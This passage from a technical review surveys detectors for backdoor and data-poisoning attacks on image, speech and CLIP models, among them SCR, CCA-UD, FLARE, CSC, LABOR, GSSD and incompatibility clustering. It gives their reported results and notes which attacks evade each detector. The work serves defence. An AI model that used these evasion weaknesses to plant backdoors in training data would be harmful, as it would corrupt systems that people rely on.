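SCR, Yang and colleagues' detector, still compares classes but does not assume that they all vary in the same way. For each suspect example, it finds the weighted average of clean examples with the same label that is closest to the suspect's representation. If a suspect speed-limit sign is dark and tilted, for instance, the average can give more weight to clean signs that are also dark or tilted. SCR then subtracts this average from the suspect's representation, which leaves the part that the clean examples cannot reproduce.

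A large remainder may only reflect natural variation that the clean examples do not cover. SCR therefore looks for a shift shared by many examples in a class, and flags the class if its shift is unusually strong compared with the median and MAD of all classes. Within a flagged class, it removes the examples that lie furthest along the shift, using a threshold set from the clean examples.

SCR found 99.8% of the source-specific poison on CIFAR-10 and all of it on the other two datasets. Its false positive rate was 5.9% on CIFAR-10 and at most 1% on the others. SPECTRE found between 85% and 92% of the same poison, but only after Yang and colleagues supplied the target class and the number of poisoned images. The features therefore still contained a usable signal on the datasets where SCAn failed.

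SCR needs the comparison between classes. When Yang and colleagues skipped that step and filtered every class, the average false positive rate across all their attacks rose from at most 2% to between 47% and 63%, because the method found some shared shift even in clean classes. SCR is designed only for attacks on a single target class, whereas SCAn could detect several poisoned classes at once. The results also come from the team that designed SCR, and given SCAn's record, it seems wise to wait for tests by others.

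## Density-based clusters and local outliers

Activation Clustering and SCAn both split a suspect class into exactly two groups, but a class can contain more. Photographs of speed-limit signs might form one group by day and another by night, and an attacker who uses three triggers could add three more. A two-way split must then merge unrelated groups. Density-based clustering treats every crowded region as a cluster, however many there are, and leaves isolated points out of the clusters.

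### Clusters as crowded regions

DBSCAN, the best-known algorithm of this kind, has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of points. A point is a core point if at least that many points, counting itself, lie within the radius. DBSCAN starts a cluster at a core point, adds every point within the radius, and does the same from each new core point it adds. A border point lies within the radius of a core point but has too few neighbours to be one itself, so the cluster doesn't grow any further from it. DBSCAN labels the remaining points as noise.

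For the points 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 9, 10 and 20 on a line, with a radius of 1 and a minimum of three points, the core points are 2, 3 and 9. Since 2 and 3 are within the radius of each other, the points from 1 to 4 form one cluster. The points from 8 to 10 form another, and 20 is noise. The best two-way split by the k-means criterion instead puts 20 on its own and the other seven points together, because a point that distant would add so much to the squared distances in any cluster it joined.

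DBSCAN also handles clusters of very different sizes better than k-means does, which matters because poison is often a small minority. But the result depends on the settings. In the example, a radius of 4 merges the two groups, and a radius of 0.5 labels every point as noise. A single radius also works poorly when some clusters are much tighter than others. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) uses a related algorithm, OPTICS, for this reason. OPTICS isolated the poison in a few clusters, but the defender still had to work out which ones.

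### Testing whether a cluster carries a trigger

In *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023), Guo, Tondi and Barni identify poisoned clusters by experiment. Their method, CCA-UD, adds whatever is distinctive about a cluster to clean examples of other classes, and checks whether the network then assigns those examples to the cluster's class. The defender needs a network trained on the suspect data and a small clean set, for which the experiments used 100 images drawn at random from all the classes. For each class, they then:

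1. reduce the representations to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and run DBSCAN with a radius of 0.8 and a minimum of 20 neighbours;
2. flag any noise points as poison;
3. average the full representations in each cluster and subtract the average of the clean examples of that class;
4. add this difference to the representations of clean examples from all the other classes, and set any negative values to zero;
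5. flag the cluster if the network now assigns a large enough fraction of them to the cluster's class.

Suppose a network computes three features that respond, in order, to digits, an octagonal shape and a yellow sticker. Its score for "speed limit" is the first feature plus twice the third, and its score for "stop" is the second. Clean speed-limit signs average (4, 1, 0), and a cluster of stickered stop signs labeled "speed limit" averages (1, 4, 5). The difference is (−3, 3, 5). Adding it to a clean stop sign at (1, 4, 0) and setting the negative value to zero gives (0, 7, 5), which scores 10 for "speed limit" and 7 for "stop", so the network classifies the stop sign as a speed limit. A cluster of dark but genuine speed-limit signs at (3, 1, 0) differs from the clean average by only (−1, 0, 0), and adding that difference to the stop sign doesn't change its classification.

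Activation Clustering's exclusionary reclassification requires training a new network for each round, while this test uses only the existing one. The test can also catch clean-label poison, because it depends on how the trigger affects other images and not on whether the label is wrong.

The results in the table are averages over a range of poison shares, and the widest range is 2.5% to 55%. The ramp is a gradual change in brightness across the image.

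| Data | Attack | Recall | False positive rate in the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small patch, dirty-label | 98.3% | 5.1% |
| MNIST | Ramp, dirty-label | 97.5% | 5.0% |
| MNIST | Small patch, clean-label | 96.6% | 5.0% |
| 16 kinds of road sign | Faint stripes, dirty-label | 96.5% | 5.8% |
| Pictures of clothes | Ramp, clean-label | 100% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch, source-specific patch, warping | 99.6% | 0.2% |
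| Faces of 12 people | Patch, dirty-label | 98.8% | 0.0% |

The false positive rates near 5% follow from the threshold, which Guo and colleagues set so that the method would flag about 5% of clean images. When poison is rare, the defender therefore loses many clean images for each poisoned one removed. On MNIST, when 2.5% of the target class is poisoned, the class contains about 154 poisoned images, and CCA-UD found 91% of them. If the false positive rate were the same in every class, the defender would discard some 3,000 genuine digits to remove 140 poisoned ones.

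Because the test doesn't depend on cluster size, it still works when poison is the majority. With 55% patch poison, CCA-UD found all of it. SCAn found 0.2% and flagged the genuine images instead, because it treats the smaller group as the poison. On the face data, with three triggers and three different target classes, CCA-UD had a recall of 99.7% and a false positive rate of 0.6%.

The averages cover only attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time. Clean-label attacks on MNIST reached that level for three to five of the ten target classes, so those results come from few runs.

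### Combining all the layers

CCA-UD examines one class at a time, in one layer. Hou, Luo and colleagues designed FLARE for attacks with no single target class. In an all-to-all attack, like the one Chen and colleagues used on MNIST, the attacker labels triggered images from each class as the next class. In an untargeted attack, the attacker only wants the model to be wrong and gives each triggered image a random label.

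In *FLARE* (2024), Hou, Luo and colleagues plotted the features of CIFAR-10 images at several depths of a network and found that the layer where poisoned images stood out varied with the attack. With an all-to-all patch attack, poisoned and clean images were visibly separated in the early and middle layers, but the separation faded in the deep layers, which most other methods use. With an all-to-all attack that warps the image, most layers showed no clear separation.

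FLARE therefore uses every hidden layer. A layer produces many feature maps, each a grid showing how strongly one filter responds at different places in the image. From each map, FLARE keeps the most unusual value, judged by the mean and variance that the network recorded for that filter during training. It joins these values into one list per image and compresses the lists with UMAP. It then clusters the whole dataset at once, without using labels or clean examples.

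The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups points at every radius instead of just one. As the radius shrinks, loose clusters break apart before tight ones. FLARE measures a cluster's stability as the density level at which it breaks up minus the level at which it first appears, where the level is one divided by the radius. Suppose a clean cluster and a poisoned cluster both appear at a radius of 5, which is a level of 0.2. If the clean one breaks up at a radius of 2, its stability is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the poisoned one lasts until the radius is 0.5, its stability is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. FLARE splits the dataset into two clusters and flags the more stable one.

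This works only if the clean images form one cluster. The network's last layers separate the classes, so using them would split the clean images into about ten clusters on CIFAR-10. FLARE therefore discards layers from the end, one at a time, until the larger cluster's stability exceeds a threshold, normally 0.02. Without this step, the false positive rate in one test was 20%.

Hou and colleagues report that with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, FLARE found at least 95% of the poisoned examples in 21 of 22 attacks and 80.5% in the other, untargeted warping. It never flagged more than 0.3% of the clean examples. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, it found at least 93.7% of the poisoned examples in ten attacks. FLARE always flags one of its two clusters, but on clean data that cluster held only 0.01% of CIFAR-10 and 2.9% of Tiny-ImageNet.

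Activation Clustering found less than 1% of the poison in every all-to-all and untargeted attack on CIFAR-10. This is surprising because its results on MNIST were near-perfect, and Chen and colleagues poisoned every class there too. On CIFAR-10, it flagged about 10% of the clean images, which is roughly the number of genuine images in one class, and accuracy after retraining fell by about ten percentage points in most cases. The method may have correctly separated the genuine images in one class from the poisoned ones but then discarded the genuine ones, which would fit both figures.

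A 10% poisoning rate is also high. If all the poison has one label, it makes up about half of that class. Hou and colleagues still found nearly all the poison when they lowered the rate to 2% for five attacks, but those 1,000 images would still be about a sixth of a single target class. An attack that Qi and colleagues designed to reduce the separation between poisoned and clean features lowered recall to 92.1%, with a false positive rate of 1.05%.

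There is little room for error in setting the threshold. Values from 0.01 to 0.03 worked for all five attacks in one test. At 0.04, the false positive rate rose from 0% to 34% for a clean-label attack, and at 0.05 it reached 41% for an all-to-all attack. A defender who did not know which images were poisoned would see only that the flagged cluster had become very large. The method adds little computation, taking 180 seconds after 1,365 seconds of training.

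### Clustering during the first epochs

Clean images also stay together early in training, before the network has learned to tell the classes apart. Shi, Guo and colleagues (*CSC*, 2026) use this in a method called Cluster Segregation Concealment. They argue that a network learns a trigger faster than ordinary content, so the poisoned images form a separate cluster while the clean classes still overlap.

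After each of the first ten epochs, the method takes the second-to-last layer's representations of the whole dataset and compresses them with t-SNE, which also keeps neighbours close together. It then runs DBSCAN with a radius of 3. Because any one early epoch is unreliable, it pools the suspicious clusters from all ten epochs and treats everything in them as poison. It needs no clean data and no estimate of the amount of poison.

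Shi and colleagues give two versions of the rule for flagging a suspicious cluster. In one, the cluster must not be the largest, and its examples must either all share one label, as poison with a single target class would, or include every label, as poison spread over all classes would. In the other, every cluster except the largest is suspicious. Both versions count a clean class that has formed its own cluster as poison, so the method depends on stopping before that happens. Pooling makes the timing more important, because a mistake in one epoch stays in the final result.

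The published results suggest that such mistakes were rare on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 94.9% |
| Overlaid picture | 98.9% | 100% |
| Periodic stripes, clean-label | 100% | 94.2% |
| Altered images with a patch, clean-label | 100% | 99.3% |
| Warping | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| Overlay designed to reduce separation | 98.2% | 84.6% |

The other four attacks gave similar results. Across all ten, precision was at least 98.2%, and only the last attack in the table had a recall below 94%. If 10% of the data was poisoned, as it was when the team chose the radius, these figures imply a false positive rate below 0.2%. Changing the minimum number of neighbours from 10 to 70 made little difference. But the radius of 3 was the best compromise in tests on CIFAR-10, so another dataset might need a different radius.

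After training, the method puts the flagged images in a new class and retrains only the network's last layer for ten epochs. A stop sign with a sticker should then fall into the new class instead of "speed limit". On CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 96.6% to 0.02%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94.7% to 94.4%. Results were similar on GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, but they measure only the repaired model, not the detection of individual images. An attack also counts as a failure if the stop sign is put in the new class, even though the model has not recognised the sign.

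The early-learning assumption does not hold for every attack. Hou and colleagues tracked the first ten epochs of training and found that all-to-all and untargeted backdoors developed more slowly than accuracy on ordinary images. Some untargeted backdoors still hardly worked after ten epochs. None of the twelve attacks that Shi and colleagues tested was untargeted.

### Scoring isolated points

If the poisoned examples are too few to form a cluster, a defender can score each point by how isolated it is. The simplest score is the point's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, which is large in sparse regions. But some kinds of clean data are naturally sparse, so this score would flag them too.

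Local outlier scores correct for this by comparing a point with its own neighbours. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) of a point q is

SLOF(q) = average of k-dist(q) / k-dist(o) over the k nearest neighbours o of q

where k-dist is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. Suppose an image has a k-dist of 30, while each of its neighbours has a k-dist of 10. Its score is 3, so it is much more isolated than they are. An unusual photograph in a varied part of the dataset might also have a k-dist of 30, but if its neighbours do too, it scores 1.

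A variant called dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) accounts for the number of dimensions the data have around each neighbour. On a flat surface, a circle with three times the radius has nine times the area, so a point that needs a circle three times as wide as another point's to reach the same number of neighbours is in a region one-ninth as dense. DAO raises each ratio of distances to the power of the local number of dimensions, which here turns the 3 into a 9.

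### Captioned images from the web

These scores need no class labels, so they suit CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining), which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a photograph and its caption get similar representations. CLIP trains on millions of image-caption pairs from the web, and poisoning a tiny fraction of them can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) planted one by poisoning 0.01% of the 2.3 million image-caption pairs they had from the CC3M dataset, or about 230 pairs. In the basic attack, the poisoned images carried a small black-and-white patch and had captions about bananas.

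They scored each image by comparing it with the images and captions in a random batch of 2,048 pairs, with k set to 16. They tested two image encoders, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B-16. The table gives the AUROC of plain k-dist and SLOF when 0.01% to 0.1% of the data was poisoned. DAO performed much like SLOF.

| Attack | ResNet-50, k-dist | ResNet-50, SLOF | ViT-B-16, k-dist | ViT-B-16, SLOF |
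|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.964 |
| Patch, clean-label | 0.968 | 0.971 | 0.692 | 0.715 |
| Photo filter | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| Overlaid picture | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.884 |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.783 | 0.862 |
| Targeted poisoning, no trigger | >0.999 | >0.999 | 0.957 | 0.985 |

The transformer's two weakest results were on attacks that succeeded against it only 19% and 36% of the time. A defender who wants to train a different encoder can still clean the data with ResNet-50 first. Correcting for local density helped little with ResNet-50 and often made the ranking worse with the transformer.

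Scoring all of CC3M took about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, while two detectors designed for labelled data took 4.1 and 11.2 hours. Training the first CLIP model takes more compute, roughly 100 GPU hours.

When poison is this rare, the defender discards mostly clean data even with an excellent ranking. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores, about 230,000, and retrained. The success rate of the patch attack fell from 100% to 0%, and the attack with three triggers and several targets fell from 75% to 15%. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on average. Many of the discarded pairs were probably of little use, because the highest-scoring ones included placeholders reading "this image is no longer available" with the original captions attached. Removing 1% of pairs was enough against the patch attack.

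The scores also led Huang and colleagues to 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. They suspected an accidental backdoor and used optimisation to search for a trigger. The pattern they found made their model classify 92% of other photographs as the cake. A second pattern made a publicly released model do the same with 99% of photographs. These results suggest a backdoor but do not prove it, because optimisation can also find patterns that fool a model without one.

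### When poison looks dense and when it looks sparse

CSC and FLARE look for poison in tight clusters, while the CLIP detector looks for isolated points. Huang and colleagues observe that poisoned CLIP images also cluster tightly, far from the clean data, because they share a trigger. They look isolated because the detector processes only 2,048 pairs at a time. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, most batches contain no poisoned image, and a batch with one rarely contains a second. When a poisoned image is the only one in its batch, its 16 nearest neighbours are all clean and far away.

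In a batch of 2,048 images, a poisoned image's 16th-nearest neighbour can also be poisoned once the batch contains 17 poisoned images, or 0.8%. When Huang and colleagues raised the poisoned fraction of a batch in steps from 0.1% to 12.5%, the k-dist of poisoned images fell sharply while that of clean images barely changed. With a larger k, this drop happens at higher poisoning rates. At a rate of 10%, a batch has about 205 poisoned images, so the 256 nearest neighbours of a poisoned image must include clean ones. Huang and colleagues report that local outlier scores kept working up to that rate.

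Zhu, Jin and colleagues search for the opposite pattern in *DIFT* (AAAI 2026). They studied contrastive learning on images alone, in which a network learns without labels by giving similar representations to two altered copies of the same picture. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the poison formed the densest regions of the representation space. Their detector therefore ranks images with the smallest k-dist first, instead of those with the largest.

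Some clean images are also densely packed, so the detector compares each candidate with ten clean images per class and drops any candidate that is close to a class. It keeps only the candidates that recur from one epoch to the next, then uses them to label similar images nearby as poison too. This labeling greatly increased recall on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although precision sometimes fell.

Zhu and colleagues then fine-tune the network to push the poisoned representations apart and continue training on the other images. After this, one attack succeeded at most 5.3% of the time across three datasets and three training algorithms. When they instead filtered the data with DBSCAN and retrained, it succeeded between 37% and 75% of the time. Detection accounts for only part of the difference, since the success rate was still 86% in one test without the fine-tuning step.

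Ranking by SLOF and ranking by density can each miss poisoned images that the other finds. If a poisoned image has more than k near-identical copies among the points compared, its neighbours are as tightly packed as it is, so its SLOF is close to 1, like that of an ordinary image. If it has fewer than k, its k-dist is large, and a search for the densest points ranks it near the bottom. The 230 patched images in CC3M could be isolated in a batch of 2,048 but are probably dense in a search of all 2.3 million.

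CCA-UD partly covers both cases because it tests the clusters and also flags the noise. Fewer than 20 poisoned examples in a region of their own cannot produce a core point, so DBSCAN labels them as noise. But if they lie close enough to a clean cluster, DBSCAN includes them in that cluster, and their trigger has almost no effect on the average that CCA-UD tests.

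## Comparing labels with clusters learned without labels

An image of a stop sign with a sticker is hard to find by its position alone when it lies in the middle of a cluster of ordinary stop signs. But if it is labelled "speed limit", its label differs from its neighbours' labels. A defender can search for such mismatches, provided that the features group images by what they show.

A network trained on the poisoned labels is a poor source of such features, because learning the trigger can pull stickered stop signs away from the others. Self-supervised learning, such as contrastive learning on images alone, uses no labels, so the network doesn't learn to connect stickers with speed limits, and a stickered stop sign should stay among the other stop signs. Comparing labels with clusters therefore works best if the network has ignored the trigger, unlike Activation Clustering and spectral signatures,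 which work only if the network has learned it.

### Filtering spoken commands

Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification*, built a filter of this kind for one-second recordings of spoken words. The dataset has ten commands, such as "yes" and "left", a class for silence and a large class for miscellaneous words. The defender:

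1. trains a network called DINO on all the recordings, without their labels;
2. splits its features into 1,000 clusters with k-means;
3. finds the commonest label in each cluster and discards the recordings with any other label;
4. uses what remains to fit a linear discriminant analysis (LDA), applies it to the features of the whole dataset, and repeats the clustering and filtering.

DINO, short for "distillation with no labels", trains two copies of a network, the student and the teacher. Both receive the same recording with different noise and echo added, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the directions that best separate the classes relative to the spread within each class. Unlike DINO, it uses labels, but only those that passed the first round of filtering.

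Suppose a cluster holds 100 recordings, 92 labelled "yes" and 8 labelled "no". The filter keeps the 92 and discards the 8. Six of the discarded recordings might be poisoned recordings of "yes", to which an attacker added a clap and the label "no". The other two might be clean but unclear recordings of "no", which the filter discarded by mistake.

The filter uses far more clusters than classes because each cluster needs a clear majority, and people say the same word in many ways. With too few clusters, recordings from small classes end up in clusters where other words are the majority, so the filter discards them. If each recording had its own cluster, the filter would discard nothing. Thebaud and colleagues tried between 12 and 10,000 clusters and found 1,000 a good compromise.

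In the main experiment, they added a quiet clap to a tenth of the recordings of miscellaneous words and labelled them "left". This made 5,407 poisoned recordings, or 6.3% of the training set.

| Defence | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 99.75% |
| Activation Clustering | 4.2% | 24.4% | 99.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 70.3% | 43.3% | 99.5% |
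| DINO and k-means | 99.6% | 7.4% | 1.7% |
| DINO, k-means and LDA | 99.7% | 5.5% | 0.25% |

A perfect filter would also have left an attack success rate of 0.25%. The comparison put the older methods at a disadvantage, though, because the dataset has only 3,577 genuine recordings of "left". Poison made up about 60% of the recordings with that label, so any rule that treats the minority as poison would discard the genuine ones. The DINO filter avoids this problem because it compares poisoned recordings with others that sound similar, here the miscellaneous words, where only one in ten recordings was poisoned.

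The filter must remove nearly all the poisoned recordings, because a few dozen can be enough to keep the backdoor working. When the trigger was a dog's bark, about 130 remained after filtering, and the attack still succeeded 22% of the time.

A defender who assumes only one target class can limit the filter to the label that looks most suspicious. This reduced the loss of clean data from 5.5% to 0.26% in the main experiment. But when Thebaud and colleagues instead poisoned recordings of "no", of which there were only about 300, the limited filter chose the wrong label and the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time.

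*Detecting Poisoning Attacks against Speech Datasets using Variational Autoencoders* (2023) describes another speech defence that also learns features without labels but clusters each class separately, as Activation Clustering does.

### Naming clusters with human help

A cluster's most common label is unreliable if most of the cluster is poisoned. Suppose a cluster holds 100 recordings of "yes", and an attacker has changed 60 of the labels to "no". The filter keeps those 60 and discards the 40 with correct labels. A person who listened to a few recordings would label the cluster correctly.

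*Just a little human intelligence feedback!* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses human judgement in this way. Its method, LABOR, trains an ordinary classifier on the suspect data and separately divides the data into as many clusters as there are classes, without using labels. A person inspects up to 20 examples from each cluster and names the cluster after the class that most of them belong to. LABOR then removes every example whose predicted class differs from its cluster's name. For example, a backdoored classifier predicts "speed limit" for a stop sign with a sticker on it, so LABOR removes the image if it is in the cluster named "stop sign".

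If 80% of a cluster belongs to one class, the majority class among 15 random examples from the cluster is the right name for it 99.6% of the time. Naming the clusters for CIFAR-10's ten classes this way requires labeling at most 200 images. But 80% may only be the average across clusters, and a cluster that is half cats and half dogs has no single correct name.

When 500 CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, LABOR removed 5,253 images, at least 4,753 of them clean. Attack success fell from 99.7% to 11.7%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 93.0% to 92.7%. Results were similar for a source-specific backdoor, and for speech and text. Some of the remaining 11.7% may not be due to the backdoor, because if the test images included the target class, about a tenth of them would count as successes for any accurate model.

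Other figures are harder to reconcile. In an all-to-all attack, Luo and colleagues poisoned 5,000 images and LABOR removed 4,732 images, so at least 268 poisoned images remained. Many more probably remained, because the clustering put about 17.5% of CIFAR-10 images in the wrong cluster, which alone should cause thousands of false alarms. Yet attack success fell from 61.8% to 9.6%. The published results include neither recall nor the false positive rate, so they do not show how much of the poison LABOR finds.

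### Modelling each class in self-supervised features

*Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning* (Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić, 2024) estimates how probable an example's features are under each class, whereas clusters show only whether the example fits its label. The method, GSSD, learns features with the contrastive method SimCLR, then trains a normalising flow for each label. A normalising flow converts complicated data into a normal distribution and back, so it can compute a probability density at any point.

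Sabolić and colleagues found that triggers affect these features in two ways. Most leave them nearly intact, so a stickered stop sign still looks like a stop sign. Others disturb the features so much that the poisoned images lie far from every clean class. GSSD has a test for each case:

- **Intact features.** The "speed limit" model has trained on stickered stop signs, so it also gives fairly high densities to ordinary ones. GSSD flags a class if its model gives unusually high densities, on average, to examples with other labels.
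- **Disturbed features.** The poisoned images have very low densities under every model except that of the target class, which trained on them. GSSD flags a class if at least 5% of its examples form a separate group of this kind.

Within a flagged class, GSSD compares an example's highest density under any other class with its density under its own label. Suppose a genuine speed-limit sign has a density of 0.5 under "speed limit" and at most 0.01 under any other class, a ratio of 0.02. A stickered stop sign with intact features might have densities of 0.02 under "speed limit" and 0.4 under "stop sign", a ratio of 20. If the sticker disturbs the features, the densities might be 0.3 and 0.0001, a ratio of about 0.0003. High ratios are therefore suspicious in the first case and low ones in the second. (The published formula has the ratio upside down, which would reverse both rules and contradicts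 the accompanying explanation.)

GSSD treats the most suspicious 15% of the flagged class as poison, keeps the least suspicious 30% (15% if the features are disturbed) and ignores the rest. It trains a classifier on the kept examples and all the other classes. If the features are intact, it then relabels the suspected poison as the most probable other class and briefly trains the classifier on it.

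Sabolić and colleagues also ran GSSD on features from a network trained with the poisoned labels. This is the most direct test of whether learning without labels helps. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned.

| Trigger | Attack success, features learned with labels | Attack success, without labels | Accuracy, features learned with labels | Accuracy, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
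| Patch | 6.0% | 0.1% | 75.1% | 91.7% |
| Overlaid picture | 76.4% | 0.8% | 76.7% | 92.2% |
| Warping | 0.4% | 1.4% | 92.4% | 93.7% |

Learning without labels made a large difference for two of the three triggers. Features from a public CLIP model worked about as well as features from SimCLR, so a defender may not need to train a self-supervised network.

The low attack success rates do not mean that GSSD found all the poison. Against the patch attack, the correction step, which relabels some of the poison, mattered more than the filtering. When Sabolić and colleagues trained on the filtered data but skipped the correction, the attack still succeeded 95.9% of the time. When they skipped the filtering and applied the correction to the original backdoored network, it succeeded only 1.5% of the time.

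GSSD also depends on finding the target class. With 0.1% of CIFAR-10 (50 images) poisoned, it found no poisoned class, and the patch attack succeeded 99% of the time.

### Grouping examples by whether they help one another

Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, group examples by their effect on training rather than by their features. For instance, training on ordinary stop signs helps a network recognise other stop signs, but not classify stop signs with stickers as speed limits. Their method does train on the suspect labels, but on small parts of the data at a time, so that models trained on clean parts can expose labels that do not fit.

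One method measures how well a group fits together by training a model on a random part of it, such as a quarter, and measuring the error on the whole group. This is called the self-expansion error. Two groups are incompatible if adding either one to the training data does not reduce the error on the other.

Jin and colleagues prove that if every subset of the clean data is incompatible with every subset of the poisoned data, the smallest group with the lowest self-expansion error contains only one kind. Suppose such a group held 60 clean and 40 poisoned examples and had an error of 10%. This error is the weighted average of the errors on the clean and poisoned parts, so at least one part has an error of 10% or less. Training on that part alone would not increase its error, so it would form a smaller group with an error no higher than 10%. This contradicts the assumption that the original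 group was the smallest with the lowest error.

Checking every possible group is impossible, so the practical algorithm approximates the search. It trains a model on a random quarter of the data, keeps the examples with the lowest loss (a measure of how badly the model fits them), and repeats with a smaller selection each time. On CIFAR-10, it stops when the selection has shrunk to about 12% of the data, sets that group aside, and starts again on the remaining data. Three runs of eight rounds each produce 24 groups.

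The defender then trains one model on each group, and the models vote on the label of every example. If most of the groups are clean, most of the models should classify a stickered stop sign as a stop sign, and the method removes the image because it is labeled "speed limit". The method keeps an example if the winning label matches the example's own label, or if its loss is in the lower half of the losses for its class. On CIFAR-10, a final round of training recovers some of the clean images that the vote rejected.

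The voting step has its own guarantee, which requires that more than half of the data is clean and that every group is either entirely clean or entirely poisoned. A model trained on one clean group must also do better than chance on other clean groups, but no better than chance on poisoned ones. A rare kind of clean example could break this last condition, because a model trained on other clean data might do no better than chance on it, as with poison.

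Jin and colleagues counted a defence as successful if the attack worked less than 1% of the time afterwards. Their method succeeded in 134 of 165 experiments on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. On CIFAR-10 images with a small patch and a single source class, it succeeded in 22 of 24 experiments, while Activation Clustering, the next best method, succeeded in 5. Jin and colleagues' method did less well against larger triggers, such as a peace sign covering a quarter of the image's width and height. It stopped 12 of 24 such attacks on CIFAR-10, including only one of the eight in which 20% of the source class was poisoned.

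The method could miss nearly all the poisoned examples. With 1,000 birds labelled as dogs, it missed 981, and the attack succeeded 74% of the time. With 500, it missed only 47, and the attack succeeded 0.6% of the time.

### When poison agrees with its cluster

A clean-label attack doesn't change any labels, so it creates no disagreement between labels and clusters to detect. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that LABOR does not work against such attacks. Clean-label attacks are also practical against speech systems. In *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems*, Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024) poisoned 10% of a speech dataset this way and reached a 99.8% attack success rate.

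Some clean-label attacks can be detected in other ways. The changes that make the images in Turner and colleagues' attack harder to classify also disturb self-supervised features. GSSD therefore reduced the attack's success rate from 99.3% to 0.06%. The defence in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) first looks for images that CLIP classifies with low confidence, which often have wrong labels. To find clean-label poison, it then looks for images that the suspect model classifies with unusually high confidence.

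Incompatibility clustering stopped 41 of 45 clean-label attacks, all versions of Turner and colleagues' method. The poison made the network better at recognising genuine members of the poisoned class but worse at recognising other classes, so overall accuracy on clean data still fell. Khaddaj and colleagues note that a suitably designed clean-label attack could violate the incompatibility assumption and remain undetected.

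A strong trigger can make the comparison fail even when the labels are wrong. When Thebaud and colleagues raised the clap from 10% of its original volume to 50%, the filter removed only one of the 5,407 poisoned recordings. The clap had probably become the most distinctive sound in each recording, so DINO grouped the recordings by the clap instead of by the word. Every recording in such a cluster is labelled "left", so the filter detects no mismatch.

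Tejankar (2023), in *Defending Against Patch Based Backdoor Attacks on Self Supervised Learning*, uses the same effect for defence. Images with the same patch lie close together in self-supervised features, so clustering helps to locate the trigger. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) describes earlier attacks on self-supervised training itself, which planted backdoors by poisoning a small part of the unlabelled data.

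### Clean examples that do not fit

These methods remove examples whose labels look wrong, whatever the reason. Discarding an example that was mislabelled by mistake usually does little harm, although correcting its label would be better. Losing unusual but correctly labelled examples is a greater concern. If the features place one regional pronunciation of "no" among recordings of "go", the speech filter discards every recording of that pronunciation, and the retrained model may not recognise it. The average drop in accuracy can look small even if a rare group is removed entirely. Incompatibility clustering typically discarded between 3,600 and 4,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, and accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

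The speech filter removed 5.45% of the recordings in a dataset with no poison, almost the same as the 5.50% of clean data it removed during the main attack, so the amount discarded does not show whether an attack took place. Their labels are more informative. In the main attack, more than half of the discarded recordings were labelled "left", although that label made up about a tenth of the dataset.

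## Finding targeted poisons whose labels look correct

Targeted poison can have labels that look correct, as in Shafahi and colleagues' attack. To make a model classify one particular stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the attacker slightly alters photographs of speed-limit signs so that their features resemble those of the stop sign. A model trained to classify the altered photographs as speed-limit signs tends to classify the stop sign as one too, because its features are similar.

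This kind of poison is harder to detect than a backdoor because the poisoned images have no common trigger to make them cluster, and a few dozen of them may barely affect a class's statistics. Looking at the images helps little. *SAGE* cites a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images in attacks that alter features but keep the labels.

The poisoned images are labeled "speed limit", which fits their content, but they lie among stop signs in feature space. The filters in the previous section wouldn't catch this mismatch, because they look for labels that disagree with an image's content. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, calls attacks of this kind "feature space attacks".

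The victim's training method affects how clear the mismatch is. Many developers take a pretrained network, keep most of its layers fixed as a feature extractor, and train only a new last layer. The features then never change, so an attacker who knows the network can position the poisoned images accurately, and the defender can measure their positions in the same feature space. If the victim trains from scratch, the features form during training and the attacker can only estimate them. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman looked for the smallest subset of 500 poisoned images that still made the attack succeed in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022). That subset was about 90% of the images with a fixed extractor and 8% with training from scratch.

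### A vote among the nearest neighbours

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proposed a filter that compares each training image with the k images whose features are closest in the layer before the output. The filter drops the image if its label is not the most common one among these neighbours. It can catch even a single poisoned image, because the neighbours would all belong to the targeted image's class, such as stop signs.

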